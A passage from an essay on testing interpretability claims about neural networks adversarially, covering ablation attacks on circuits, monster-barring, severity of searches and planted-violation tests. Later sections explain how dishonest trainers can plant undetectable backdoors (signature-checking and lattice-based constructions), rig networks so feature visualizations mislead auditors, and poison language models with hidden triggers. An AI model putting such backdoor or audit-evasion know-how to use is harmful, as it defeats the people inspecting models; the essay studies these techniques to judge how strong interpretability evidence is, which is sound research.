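Another of their examples can be checked against the real model. After "<u,v", the model predicts a closing ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing a group of attention pieces in the second of its four layers (layer 1, counting from 0) cuts this to 0.015, so the group matters. Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the same group from their circuit for this prompt. With all the pieces outside the circuit switched off, the probability stayed at about 1, which would suggest that the group is irrelevant. Under attack, it fell to 0.021, close to the real model's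 0.015. The attack itself may have caused part of that fall, but the princess circuit kept a probability of 0.443 under a similar attack.

Bushnaq and colleagues think that results like these cast doubt on most circuits in the literature, since the usual methods of finding circuits don't test them adversarially. This is plausible, and the indirect-object results also suggest it. But the detailed examples from Bushnaq and colleagues cover a handful of prompts in one small model.

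### Is complete robustness too much to ask?

Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because an attack can exploit random interference. Their appendix on the reconstruction losses explains this for a network with more circuits than neurons.

On any one input, most of the circuits are dormant, but each dormant circuit still adds a little interference to the output. These contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, so the network works. An attacker can prevent the cancellation by removing the dormant circuits whose contributions are negative and keeping the ones whose contributions are positive.

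Suppose 10,000 dormant circuits each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to some output. Their sum typically has a magnitude of about 1, and random masks typically change it by about 0.6. Removing exactly the negative ones raises it by about 50. A decomposition of this network into its true circuits would therefore fail under the attack, even though it would be the right description by any ordinary standard.

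Bushnaq and colleagues make the attacker use the same r for every text in a batch. This keeps the attacker from exploiting the random signs on one text, because a choice that fits them will be wrong for the next. The attacker can still find a systematic defect, which will show up on many texts at once. In the made-up network, if the signs are independent across 128 texts, the best shared r can push the output in a given direction by only about 3.5 on average, compared with 50 when r is chosen separately for each text.

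But the attack in the table already works under this restriction, so noise specific to a single text can't explain a divergence of 40.2. By the researchers' own reasoning, much of that divergence should count as a systematic defect. Some doubt remains, because 3.5 is about six times the effect of random masks, and an attacker who can choose tens of thousands of values can partly fit the noise of 128 texts.

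Applying the damaging r found on one batch to new texts would show whether the attack had fitted noise. If it had, the divergence should fall to about the level that random masks produce. If the divergence stays high, the decomposition is wrong in a way that affects text in general. Larger batches would also help, since quadrupling the number of texts halves the divergence an attack can gain by fitting noise.

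By the end of training, the attack that persisted from batch to batch reached a divergence of only 0.57, which suggests that its values did not remain very damaging on new text. However, the figure is hard to interpret because the decomposition had spent 400,000 steps adapting to that particular attack.

The attack may also be too strict because a real mechanism may consist of several rank-one pieces, and the attacker can remove one and leave the others, even though nobody would want to remove only part of a mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues group pieces into larger components only after training, so the attack treats each piece separately. They don't know how much this matters in practice.

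Their practical fallback is to require robustness only to removals that people will realistically perform. This works for editing, because someone who erases a model's knowledge of biology is extremely unlikely to choose a disastrous combination of removals by accident.

The case for requiring robustness to every conceivable r is less convincing for the purpose Bushnaq and colleagues care about most, which is combining explanations of single texts into an explanation of the whole model. Suppose one set of pieces explains a pronoun in one text and another set explains a closing bracket in a second text. For the explanations to combine, the two sets together should still give the right output on both texts. Robustness to every conceivable r would guarantee this, but it is more than the goal requires.

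An attack limited to switching on whole sets of pieces, where each set matters on some other text, would test the goal directly and have far less freedom to fit noise piece by piece. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest something close to this to strengthen their attack. It might work even better as the standard that a decomposition has to meet.

The practical defense fails for a claim about every possible input, because an adversarial input can make the same small leaks add up even when no weight is removed. Bushnaq and colleagues accept part of this objection, granting that the dormant circuits are somewhat involved in the computation and calling the short description mostly rather than completely faithful.

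### Inputs that the ablation search never tries

An ablation search changes the weights but not the input text, so it tests a decomposition only on inputs from the dataset. Suppose a network computes x₁ + ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1.5), where x₂ and x₃ are each 0 or 1 and are never both 1 in the data. The ReLU term is 0 on every input in the dataset, so an importance network would rate it unimportant, and no attack on the masks could produce any divergence. On the new input (0, 1, 1), the full network outputs 0.5 and the simplified model outputs 0. A backdoor whose trigger is missing from the data has this form.

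In the decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, the importance network may also rate a piece as unimportant on unfamiliar text even when the model relies on it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that a circuit's agreement with the model on one sample is weak evidence, because the circuit could compute a very different function that happens to match the model's on that sample. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso expect their circuits to do worse outside the templates, where people can give each other more than eight kinds of object.

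A full test would search over inputs and ablations together, and a counterexample would be a pair (x, r) of an input x and an ablation r. In a language model, one could use token search to find texts on which the outputs of the simplified and full models differ most, then optimize the ablation masks adversarially on those texts, and repeat. Both steps use existing methods, but combining them takes a lot of compute because the masks must be optimized again for every new text.

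For a claim read from a single bilinear layer, the largest dropped eigenvalue gives the worst-case error over inputs of length 1. The worst-case error is the same if an attacker can also choose to remove only some of the dropped terms, or to weaken them, because the worst input already activates a single dropped term at full strength, with no other term to cancel it.

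## Whether an unnatural input can refute a mechanism claim

Many violating inputs don't resemble photographs or human writing. Suppose a search finds the speckled image imagined earlier, which activates a curve unit as strongly as a clean arc does, even though nobody can see a curve in it. Researchers can agree that the image activates the unit and still disagree about whether it refutes the claim that the unit detects curves, because they disagree about which inputs a mechanism claim covers.

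### Every input counts

A claim read from weights alone isn't restricted to a dataset, and the network applies the same weights to a photograph as to static. On this view, an image of static that violates the claim is as good a counterexample as a photograph. Similarly, if a programmer says that a function returns the larger of two numbers, a wrong answer for −1 and −2 refutes the claim even if most users enter positive numbers.

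Turner and colleagues begin *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* with the hope of reading a network the way people read a computer program, through a description that doesn't depend on context. If someone presents a reading of the weights as such a description, any input that violates it refutes it, however strange the input is. Turner and colleagues don't draw this conclusion themselves.

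Unnatural inputs also matter in practice. Attackers choose their own inputs, and a backdoor may respond only to images that no ordinary dataset contains, so a claim that covers only ordinary images is little help against either.

But almost no label meets this standard. When a layer's features overlap, some combination of other features will usually activate the one in question, so a researcher who knows about superposition can predict that a counterexample exists before searching for one. Its existence is therefore not very informative, although its size and cause may be.

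### Mechanisms have working conditions

A pendulum clock stops when someone lays it on its side. This doesn't refute the usual explanation of how it keeps time, because the explanation assumes the clock is upright. Someone who thinks of networks this way will reply that the speckled image doesn't refute the mechanism claim, because the claim assumes a natural input.

Philosophers of science have defended this view of mechanisms in general. Nancy Cartwright argues that regular behavior usually comes from a stable arrangement of parts shielded from interference, so a law describing that behavior holds only while the parts stay shielded. Carl Craver, who writes about explanation in neuroscience, distinguishes a mechanism's components from its background conditions. Roughly, a part is a component if changing the part changes what the whole does and activating the whole changes the part. People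 can't recall a word without a beating heart, but the heart is only a background condition of recall.

Among interpretability researchers, the team at Goodfire takes a related view when it asks for robustness only to removals that people will realistically perform.

The clock analogy has two weaknesses. Tipping a clock changes the forces on its parts, but a network does the same arithmetic on an image of static as on a photograph. People also know what conditions a clock needs independently of any particular failure, whereas the usual condition for a network, that the input should resemble the training data, is vague and can't be read from the weights.

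An unnatural input doesn't refute a claim about what training selected a unit for. "This unit is there to detect curves" can be true even if the unit also activates on a strange input with no curve in it, just as hearts are for pumping blood even though they also make a sound. "This unit computes a curve score" is a claim about what the unit does, so the same input can count against it. Researchers often switch between these two kinds of claim without saying so.

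### Deciding on the domain first

Lakatos (1963) describes the same dispute in mathematics in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*. An imaginary class has conjectured that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher's proof begins by cutting out one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat, as if it were rubber.

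A pupil then offers a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside, for which the total is 4. Gamma, another pupil, thinks one counterexample is enough and wants to scrap the conjecture. Delta calls the hollow cube "a monster, a pathological case, not a counterexample" and redefines "polyhedron" to exclude it. The others keep finding new cases. Two tetrahedra joined along an edge give 3, a star-shaped solid gives −6 and a picture frame gives 0. Delta answers each with another definition.

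Lakatos uses the term *monster-barring* for rescuing a claim by redefining its terms to exclude a counterexample. One pupil in his dialogue mockingly suggests defining a polyhedron as any system of polygons for which Euler's formula holds, which would settle the matter and leave nothing to investigate. Limiting a claim about a network to the inputs on which it is true does the same. Limiting it to "natural images" is better, but has the same fault if "natural" is redefined whenever a search finds a counterexample.

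The alternative is to go back to the proof. *lakatos as dialectical realist* (2009) describes how mathematicians trace the counterexample to a "guilty lemma", an assumption in the proof that may have been hidden, and make it explicit. Here the guilty lemma is that the surface can be stretched flat after one face is removed. The hollow cube's surface can't be, so the theorem now includes this property as a condition. The same condition excludes the picture frame, so mathematicians don't need a separate definition to rule it out.

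A weight-derived claim has something like a proof behind it, namely the steps from the weights to the simplified model. Take the earlier unit with a weight of 5 on one pixel and 0.1 on each of 99 others. The claim was that its output is within 1 of five times the first pixel, and the counterexample was an image with all the other pixels lit. Delta would say that nobody draws such images. The guilty lemma is that the 99 small terms stay small in total, and the repaired claim is:

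*The output is within 1 of five times the first pixel whenever the other 99 pixels add up to at most 10.*

This is true, anyone can check whether an image meets the condition, and it doesn't matter whether the image looks natural.

Lakatos's teacher takes a position between Gamma and Delta and holds that a counterexample is objective criticism only once people agree on what their terms mean. Whether an input refutes a mechanism claim therefore depends on the domain declared before the search. Ladner and Althoff follow this approach by defining a transcoder's faithfulness over a specified set of synonym swaps.

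This seems the best of the three views, but it needs two additions. First, the fairest default for a claim that states no domain is every input the network can accept, because whoever made the claim could have limited it and didn't. Second, the declared domain has to suit the claim's purpose. A claim about ordinary photographs may be true and useful for studying how a classifier works, but useless to someone who wants to know whether an attacker can fool it.

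### What strange inputs exploit

Experiments can help determine whether an adversarial input lies outside a network's normal operation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that many such inputs exploit patterns that the network also uses on ordinary images.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. If the label y is 1 or −1, the feature is *useful* when y·f(x) is positive on average, and *non-robust* when small permitted changes to the images can make that average negative. Suppose every cat photograph contains a faint texture of strength 0.01 and every dog photograph contains the same texture at −0.01. A classifier that measures only the texture makes no mistakes on ordinary photographs, but subtracting 0.02 from the texture's strength in each cat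 photograph makes it classify every cat as a dog.

To show that real images contain such features, the researchers chose a wrong class for each training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They changed each image slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to the wrong class, then relabeled it to match. Nearly every label in the new training set would look wrong to a person. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

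| Training labels | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered images, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered images, wrong class fixed for each original class | 43.7% |

Guessing would score 10%. The last row is the most striking, because a network that learned the visible content of those images would give each class the wrong name. The fresh network must have learned something from the tiny changes that also helps with ordinary photographs.

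Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, relates Eric Wallace's objection that the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues may only show information leaking from one network to another, because the wrong labels came from a classifier trained on correct ones. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this description but replied that only non-robust features could have carried the information.

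If they are right, such inputs weaken the defense that appeals to working conditions. Suppose the speckled image activates the curve unit through a faint texture, and the same texture contributes to the unit's response to ordinary photographs. Then "detects curves" was already an incomplete description of what the unit does on photographs, and the speckled image revealed this.

Some adversarial inputs exploit no useful features. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed such inputs, and a network trained on them doesn't learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them *adversarial bugs* and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. A bug still refutes a claim about every input, but it gives little reason to doubt a description of the network's usual behavior.

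Buckner suggests that some non-robust features may be *artefacts*, systematic patterns that the processing itself creates, rather than real patterns or random noise. One of his examples is the Gibbs phenomenon, in which a sum of smooth waves used to approximate a sudden jump in a signal overshoots near the jump. Adding more waves narrows the overshoot but does not remove it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is, so it can be used to time a heartbeat. However, it gives the wrong value for the signal there, so using it to calibrate a pacemaker's voltage would be dangerous.

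Buckner asks whether scientists should trust such features as evidence about the world. The answer is different for a mechanism claim, because the claim is about the network itself. If a network's processing makes a curve unit respond to speckles, a description of that unit should include the response, even if it is an artefact. Calling a violation an artefact is a better defense of the claim when the violation comes from the researcher's own tools, such as a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text. Buckner recommends triangulation, or asking the same question with several independent methods. A researcher could fit a second autoencoder with different settings and see whether the violation remains.

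Buckner also describes an experiment by Zhou and Firestone that makes it harder to say which inputs are unnatural. They showed people adversarial images and asked which label a computer would choose, and the people did well above chance. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog. Two judges could therefore disagree about the speckled image because one was asked "Is there a curve here?" and the other "Does anything here look like a curve?"

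### Networks that treat optimized images differently

Geirhos and colleagues, whose rigged feather unit was described earlier, provide the best evidence for discounting optimized inputs. They studied *feature visualizations*, which are images optimized to activate a unit as strongly as possible.

Their rigged circuit uses six units. Unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. Unit E is a small classifier that outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for an optimized one. Two more units, B and C, let through only one of the signals, and the output unit A adds them together. With k standing for a very large number, the wiring amounts to

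*A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))*

Suppose k = 100, D = 2 and F = 5. On a natural image, E is 1, so the donut term is ReLU(−98) = 0 and A outputs 5, the feather signal. On an optimized image, E is 0, so the feather term is 0 and A outputs 2, the donut signal. Optimizing an image to activate A therefore produces a donut. In another version, Geirhos and colleagues made it produce the Mona Lisa.

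Their other method doesn't need a classifier. It gives each unit an extra term whose bias is so negative that the term stays at zero on natural images. Optimized images produce much larger activations, which overcome the bias. In one layer of the image classifier ResNet-50, this made the visualizations of all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. On 15,878 natural images from two other datasets, one of which contained only unfamiliar kinds of object, the altered network gave the same answers as the original.

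These networks were rigged, so the researchers also examined an ordinary one, InceptionV1. For the output units of ten classes, they compared the activations produced by each unit's visualizations with those produced by natural images, layer by layer. They scaled similarity so that two natural images of different classes would typically score 0 and two of the same class would score 1. Visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network. In those layers, a cat visualization would resemble a cat photograph about as little as a pizza photograph would. Similarity rose only in the last third.

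Unfamiliarity alone doesn't seem to explain this. In all but the last few layers, natural images from the two other datasets were more similar to others of their own class than visualizations were to ordinary photographs. But visualizations may be much more unusual than either dataset.

A perfect visualization shows which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting other activations from this information can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint of the two values. No method can even be guaranteed to tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This remains true if the function is known to be convex, or if its output is known never to fall when an input rises.

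Two functions can agree at the inputs that minimize and maximize them and still differ on other inputs, even if both are just weighted sums of two pixels. For example, 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both reach their minimum of 0 when the pixels are dark and their maximum of 1 when both are fully lit. On an image with only the first pixel lit, the first function gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. Agreement at the extremes does guarantee agreement elsewhere for constant functions and for straight-line functions of one input. It gives a weaker guarantee for functions that change slowly enough.

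All this suggests that an optimized image is poor evidence of how a network processes photographs. For example, speckles in a unit's visualization are no reason to conclude that the unit responds to speckles in ordinary scenes.

The same results count equally against relying on natural images alone. The claim "unit A responds only to feathers" is false because the donut branch is part of the network, and an optimized image reveals it. In ResNet-50, nearly 16,000 natural images showed no sign of the added terms. Someone who read the weights would have found both the donut branch and the added terms, and could easily have told the two weighted sums apart.

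The impossibility results also concern a harder task than refutation. A whole function cannot be worked out from its highest and lowest points alone, but a weight-derived claim already gives a value for every input in its domain, so one wrong value refutes it.

In InceptionV1, similarity across a whole layer doesn't show whether a particular component behaved as claimed. A strange image can activate mostly unusual units and still drive the disputed unit through the weights that the claim describes.

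### Connections that exist but rarely matter

The same dispute arises over interference weights, which are connections that transmit a signal but serve no purpose. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that these weights are one cause of adversarial examples. They still think it likely, though they aren't convinced, that alignment research can mostly ignore these weights. They suspect that whether anyone can read a whole network's mechanisms may depend on this being true.

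Two toy networks trained on the same task from different random starts both had strong useful connections between features, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. A connection that appears in only one of several training runs is therefore a good candidate for interference, although researchers can rarely afford to train a large model several times.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measures each connection in a trained model in two ways. A connection's *effectiveness* is how much it changes the model's predictions on average, and its *helpfulness* is how much removing it raises the average loss. The misleadingly large connection from "IN" to "utions" is only about a thousandth as effective as the best connections from the same token, and removing it lowers the average loss. Deleting the least effective 70% of all connections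 raised the loss by only about 0.01.

So a search could easily find a text on which "IN" pushes the model toward "utions", and someone could fairly answer that this connection has no role in how the model normally works. But both measurements are averages over training text. A researcher has to choose a dataset to call a connection interference, so a claim that leaves out interference weights no longer rests on weights alone and needs a domain, like any other claim based on data.

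A connection with a low average effect can also have a large effect on rare inputs. If a connection shifts the predictions by a KL divergence of 5 on one token in 100 billion and does nothing otherwise, its average effect is 0.00000000005. That would put it among the 70% of connections that Turner and colleagues could delete with almost no loss of performance, but an attacker could choose the text on which it matters. There is also no sharp division between useful and useless connections. Nearly half of the connections they sampled had positive average helpfulness, and helpful and harmful ones were mixed together in the middle of the effectiveness range.

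### Four questions about a disputed counterexample

Suppose someone reads a pattern v from the weights of a bilinear digit classifier and claims that it adds substantially to the score for 3 only when the image has light strokes in the shape of a 3. If we flip the sign of every pixel in an image of a 3, the new image has no light strokes, because its strokes are darker than black. But it activates the pattern exactly as much as the original, because the layer squares the overlap between the image and v.

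Whether an unnatural input refutes a claim depends partly on whether the claim excluded that kind of input beforehand. If the claim covered only images with pixels between 0 and 1, the flipped digit isn't a counterexample, because it has negative pixel values. If the claim named no domain, the flipped digit refutes it, since the layer accepts negative numbers. A defender who brings up the pixel range only afterwards is monster-barring, which means narrowing a claim to exclude a counterexample. This is a mild case, because the image format had fixed the range before anyone made the claim. A rule against speckled images added after the search would not have that justification.

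A researcher can check whether a weaker form of the failure occurs on natural data by computing the overlap of v with every test digit. Suppose a typical 3 has an overlap of 3, so its squared overlap is 9, and the tolerance is half of that, 4.5. A digit that isn't a 3 then breaks the claim from the negative side if its overlap is below about −2.1. A 7 with an overlap of −2.3 would refute the claim without any unnatural image. If the lowest overlap is −0.5, its square is only 0.25, and the failure hardly affects ordinary digits. The failure clearly does affect ordinary digits for some patterns, such as the one for the digit 1 that responds to two opposite slants. Finding no violation among the test digits is weaker evidence than finding one, as the hidden terms in ResNet-50 show.

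**Do the components that the claim describes cause the failure?** For the flipped digit they do, because the activation comes from the same squared term, and subtracting that term removes it. In the feather network they don't, because the donut signal reaches unit A through B. That signal refutes "A responds only to feathers" but not "C passes the feather signal to A". Biases can change the answer for the digit. If the layer computes (v·x + 1)² instead, the original digit, with v·x = 3, gives 4² = 16, while the flipped digit, with v·x = −3, gives (−2)² = 4, so flipping the digit removes most of the response.

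A repaired claim should predict something new, which Lakatos later made a general requirement. *Science as Successful Prediction* calls a theory acceptable "only if it leads to the discovery of novel facts". Adding "except on sign-flipped images" to the claim does not meet this requirement. The false assumption in the original claim was that a larger activation means a closer resemblance to v, which isn't true once the term is squared. The repaired claim is that the term measures contrast along v in either direction. It predicts that lighting the positive and negative regions of v together will produce little activation, and that lighting only the negative regions, where a 3 has no ink, will produce a lot.

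Anyone can draw these images and run the model on them. If the negative entries of v add up to −4, setting those pixels to 1 and the rest to 0 gives a squared overlap of 16, far above the limit of 4.5. Every pixel in that image has a valid value, so the image refutes the original claim even though the defender was right to exclude the flipped digit.

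## What surviving a search does and does not show

Many searches find no counterexample, either because the claim is true or because the search was too weak to find one. How strongly this result supports the claim depends on how the search chose its inputs. Random sampling can put an upper bound on how often the claim fails. Optimization is better at finding rare failures, but it does not estimate how common they are.

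### What random sampling can bound

Suppose a researcher draws 3,000 inputs independently from some source, such as a large collection of handwritten digits, and the claim holds on all of them. If a fraction p of the source violates the claim, the chance of missing every violation in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. The researcher wants the largest p that would still give this result 5% of the time:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3*

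For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. If 3,000 draws produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who report no complications, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

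The 0.1% bound applies only to the kind of input the researcher sampled, so testing 3,000 ordinary digits doesn't limit how often the claim fails on static. The bound also fails if the researcher adjusted the claim to fit the same 3,000 inputs, because the claim was then certain to pass.

The rule counts failures but does not measure their size. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who measured how far three circuits diverge from the full model, prove a companion bound on size. Their table shows that with 1,049 independent draws, the sixth largest violation score is an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence. On average, 10.5 draws should land above the true 99th percentile. The sixth largest score falls below that percentile only if five or fewer do, which happens about 5% of the time. With only 299 draws, the largest score would be a valid bound at the same confidence, but it would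 often be much too high.

Their data don't quite fit the theorem, because pairs that share a prompt aren't independent. They suggest treating the million pairs as 1,000 draws, which gives about 93% confidence in the same bound.

Neither bound limits the worst case. A bound on the 99th percentile places no limit on the divergence for the remaining 1% of inputs. For the indirect-object circuit with unmatched replacements, the divergence was 9.25 at the 99th percentile, 10.81 at the 99.9th and 12.25 at the 99.99th, and the largest value in the sample was 14.64. The rule of three does not exclude rare violations either, since 3,000 draws will usually miss a violation that affects one input in 10,000.

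Those circuits were found using data, but both bounds require only a violation score and independent draws, so they apply unchanged to claims read from weights.

### Why a failed optimizer gives no failure rate

A gradient search of 3,000 steps also tries 3,000 inputs, but the rule of three doesn't apply to them, because each input depends on the one before. Random restarts are independent, so if 3,000 of them all fail, the researcher can conclude that at most about 0.1% of starting points lead this optimizer to a violation. The percentage could be different for another optimizer testing the same claim.

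In the earlier two-pixel example, inputs that violate the claim fill one-sixth of the domain, but half of all starting points lead to one. With a different function, nearly every starting point might lead to a single tiny peak. Gradient masking could have the opposite effect, so that the search finds a violation only when it starts on one. Unless we know which case applies, we can't use failed restarts to estimate the share of inputs that violate the claim, beyond what we could infer by treating the starting points as ordinary random draws.

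### Survival and the power of the search

A better way to judge a failed search is to estimate its *power*, the probability that it would have found a counterexample if one existed. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues more generally in *Severe Testing* (2026) that data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and if, with high probability, it "would not have passed the test so well" had it been false. A search that was very unlikely to find a violation even if one existed fails the second condition, so surviving it is almost no evidence for the claim.

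Surviving a search is not evidence for a claim that would have survived whatever the search found. Mayo (2022), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, calls this extreme case "bad evidence, no test". One example is a model that researchers at Duke University built to choose cancer treatments. A student complained that they had removed over half of the samples and kept those the model fitted best. Monster-barring, which means redefining a claim's terms to exclude counterexamples, is the same mistake.

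Severity also depends on how far the best score found falls below the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 1 and, for false claims of a particular kind, a search finds a score above 1 in 80% of cases and above 0.2 in 95%. Its power is then 0.8. If the best score it finds for a new claim is 0.2, the claim has passed with severity 0.95, because the search would have found a higher score for such a false claim 95% of the time. If the best score is 0.99, the severity is barely above 0.8. Reporting only "no counterexample found" omits this difference.

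In *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, Glymour notes that when a hypothesis survives, severity has the same formula as power with the observed result as the cutoff, although Glymour thinks the concepts differ. Glymour also objects that severity doesn't improve with more data. A false hypothesis reaches a severity above 0.9 one time in ten, however large the sample. This objection seems less damaging for a claim that has survived a search, because a false claim must also stay within the tolerance to survive, and a more powerful search makes that rarer.

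### From power to a probability

Severity measures how thoroughly a test has probed a claim, which Mayo insists is different from how probable the claim is. Calculating that probability also requires an estimate of how likely the claim was before the search.

If 100 of 200 claims are true and the search never reports a false counterexample, all 100 true claims survive. A search with a power of 0.8 refutes 80 of the 100 false claims, so 20 of the 120 survivors are false, or 17%. A search with a power of 0.2 refutes only 20, which leaves 80 false claims among 180 survivors, or 44%.

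| Chance that the claim is true before the search | Chance that a survivor is false, power 0.8 | Chance that a survivor is false, power 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 88% |
| 50% | 17% | 44% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The top row is probably closer to the truth than the middle row for a universal claim about a feature's label, because interference makes most such claims false. The bottom row illustrates Mayo's distinction. After a search with a power of 0.2, the claim is almost certainly true, but the search added very little evidence for it.

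Running a second search helps only if it can find violations that the first one missed. Two independent searches, each with a power of 0.8, would leave 4 false claims among 104 survivors, or about 4%. But if the 20 false claims that survived the first search did so because their violations lie in flat regions, a second gradient search will miss the same 20, and false claims will still make up 17% of the survivors.

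A single number for power can also obscure which false claims survive the search. Suppose half of the false claims fail on a wide region of inputs, where the search finds a violation 95% of the time, and half fail only on a narrow region, where it finds one 5% of the time. The average power is 0.5, but 95% of the surviving false claims are those that fail only on a narrow region, and ordinary use is least likely to expose these.

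### Measuring power with planted violations

A search's power is the rate at which it finds violations of false claims, but researchers usually don't know which of their claims are false. To estimate power, they can make some false claims on purpose, as Zimmermann and colleagues did when they planted adversarial images to test evaluations of defenses. If a search finds 80 of 100 planted violations, its power on violations of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%.

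Small sets of planted cases give weak estimates of a tool's success rate. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans, or hidden triggers, of three types to measure whether interpretability tools help people discover them. They tested 16 tools that highlight the important parts of an input and seven that synthesize new inputs. Twelve cases can be enough to show that a tool is bad, but if a tool found all 12, its true success rate could still be as low as 78%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

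Mayo's book describes a household version of this method. Three scales agree that Mayo has gained about four pounds, and all three correctly register the extra weight of three one-pound books. It would be a bizarre coincidence if the scales worked on the books and gave wrong readings only for a person of unknown weight. The argument is convincing because a scale responds in the same way to a pound of book and a pound of body, whereas a search may respond differently to a planted violation than to a real one.

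In software testing, success at finding planted bugs does not carry over to real ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight *fuzzers*, which feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs to make it crash, on 16 programs from a bug-finding competition. The fuzzers found 828 of 978 planted bugs but none of the 50 known bugs that people had introduced by accident. If those 50 were a random sample of real bugs, the fuzzers' detection rate for real bugs would be below about 6%, compared with 85% for planted ones.

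Bundt and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the fact that the planted bugs tended to lie near code that ordinary inputs already reach. They recommend putting bugs far from commonly executed code and giving them triggers more complicated than a simple equality check. For a mechanism claim, this would mean planting violations that lie in rarely active components and occur only when several conditions hold at once. Until someone compares planted and real violations of mechanism claims, it seems safer to treat a search's success rate on planted violations as an optimistic estimate of its success rate on real ones.

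Another option is to test the search on claims that another method has already refuted. These violations are real, but they bias the test. Bundt and colleagues warn that testing on known bugs may favor techniques similar to those that first found them.

### Counterexamples that no efficient search can find

In some cases from cryptography, a counterexample exists but any practical search has almost no chance of finding it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) how a dishonest trainer can add a hidden mechanism to any classifier and use it to change the classifier's answer on any input.

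In a simple version, the trainer divides the input's entries into n groups and chooses a secret list of n bits, one for each group. Each bit sets whether its group must have an odd or even number of non-negative entries. An added part of the network checks this, and if every group passes, the network gives whatever answer the trainer wants. The trainer can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one entry in each group. Any given input has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of passing for a randomly chosen list, or about 1 in 10³⁰ with 100 groups. With that many groups, random sampling would almost certainly never find a passing input, but anyone who read the list from the weights could construct one.

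The full version replaces the list with a *digital signature*. A secret key produces a signature for any message, and a public key lets anyone check a signature but not forge one. The network, whose weights contain only the public key, treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature.

Suppose someone claims that this network computes the same function as the original classifier. The claim is false, and the trainer can instantly write down a counterexample close to any ordinary input. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that nobody without the secret key can efficiently find one, even with access to all the weights. Their proof makes the standard cryptographic assumption that *one-way functions* exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. The result covers gradient search, evolutionary search and any other procedure whose running time grows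 only polynomially with the length of the key. These searches have almost no chance of finding a counterexample, so surviving them barely changes the probability that the claim is true.

Reading the weights can work better than searching in this case. The signature checker is visible in the weights, so a researcher might notice that the claim leaves out a large mechanism and reject the claim without finding a counterexample.

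Other constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues remove this advantage. One applies to networks with a single hidden layer of cosines whose weights are random and never trained. The dishonest trainer draws these weights from a distribution that looks random but depends on a secret vector. Adding this vector to any input flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the classification. Distinguishing these weights from honest ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and much modern cryptography is based on them. A similar construction for ReLU networks with a random hidden layer relies on a different hard problem.

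With these networks, any efficient search must succeed about equally often on honest and backdoored versions, because a difference in its success rate would reveal the backdoor. Surviving the search therefore can't help anyone distinguish them. The weakness of this version is that anyone with a single altered input and its original can subtract the original to recover the secret vector. Goldwasser and colleagues also leave open whether this kind of backdoor can survive further training, and most practical networks have trained hidden layers.

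An attacker with less control over training can't do this. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who convey the secret rule only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If a network can learn the rule from labeled examples, a defender with equally many can learn it by the same procedure. A rule that is too hard to learn can't be installed this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded when the rule was easy to learn and stayed at chance when it was hard.

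This doesn't do much to reassure someone whose search has failed, because Kaneko's defender starts with examples of working triggers. A fixed password is easy to learn from examples, but the token search described earlier never recovered a password of two or three tokens.

These results show that a large computing budget can't guarantee a search high power without some assumption about where the network came from. This doesn't imply that searches on honestly trained networks have low power, since nothing suggests that ordinary training produces signature checkers by accident. Only a certificate can rule out such counterexamples altogether.

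### Different mechanisms with the same outputs

If two mechanisms compute the same function, they give the same output on every input. Even a search with perfect power can't distinguish them if its violation score compares only outputs. Philosophers call this *contrastive underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence fits rival theories equally well.

Several different mechanisms compute XOR, for instance. One computes "A or B" and "A and B", then answers yes if only the first is true. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then answers yes if either is true. When A and B are both true, both mechanisms answer no, but the intermediate values are both 1 in the first mechanism and both 0 in the second.

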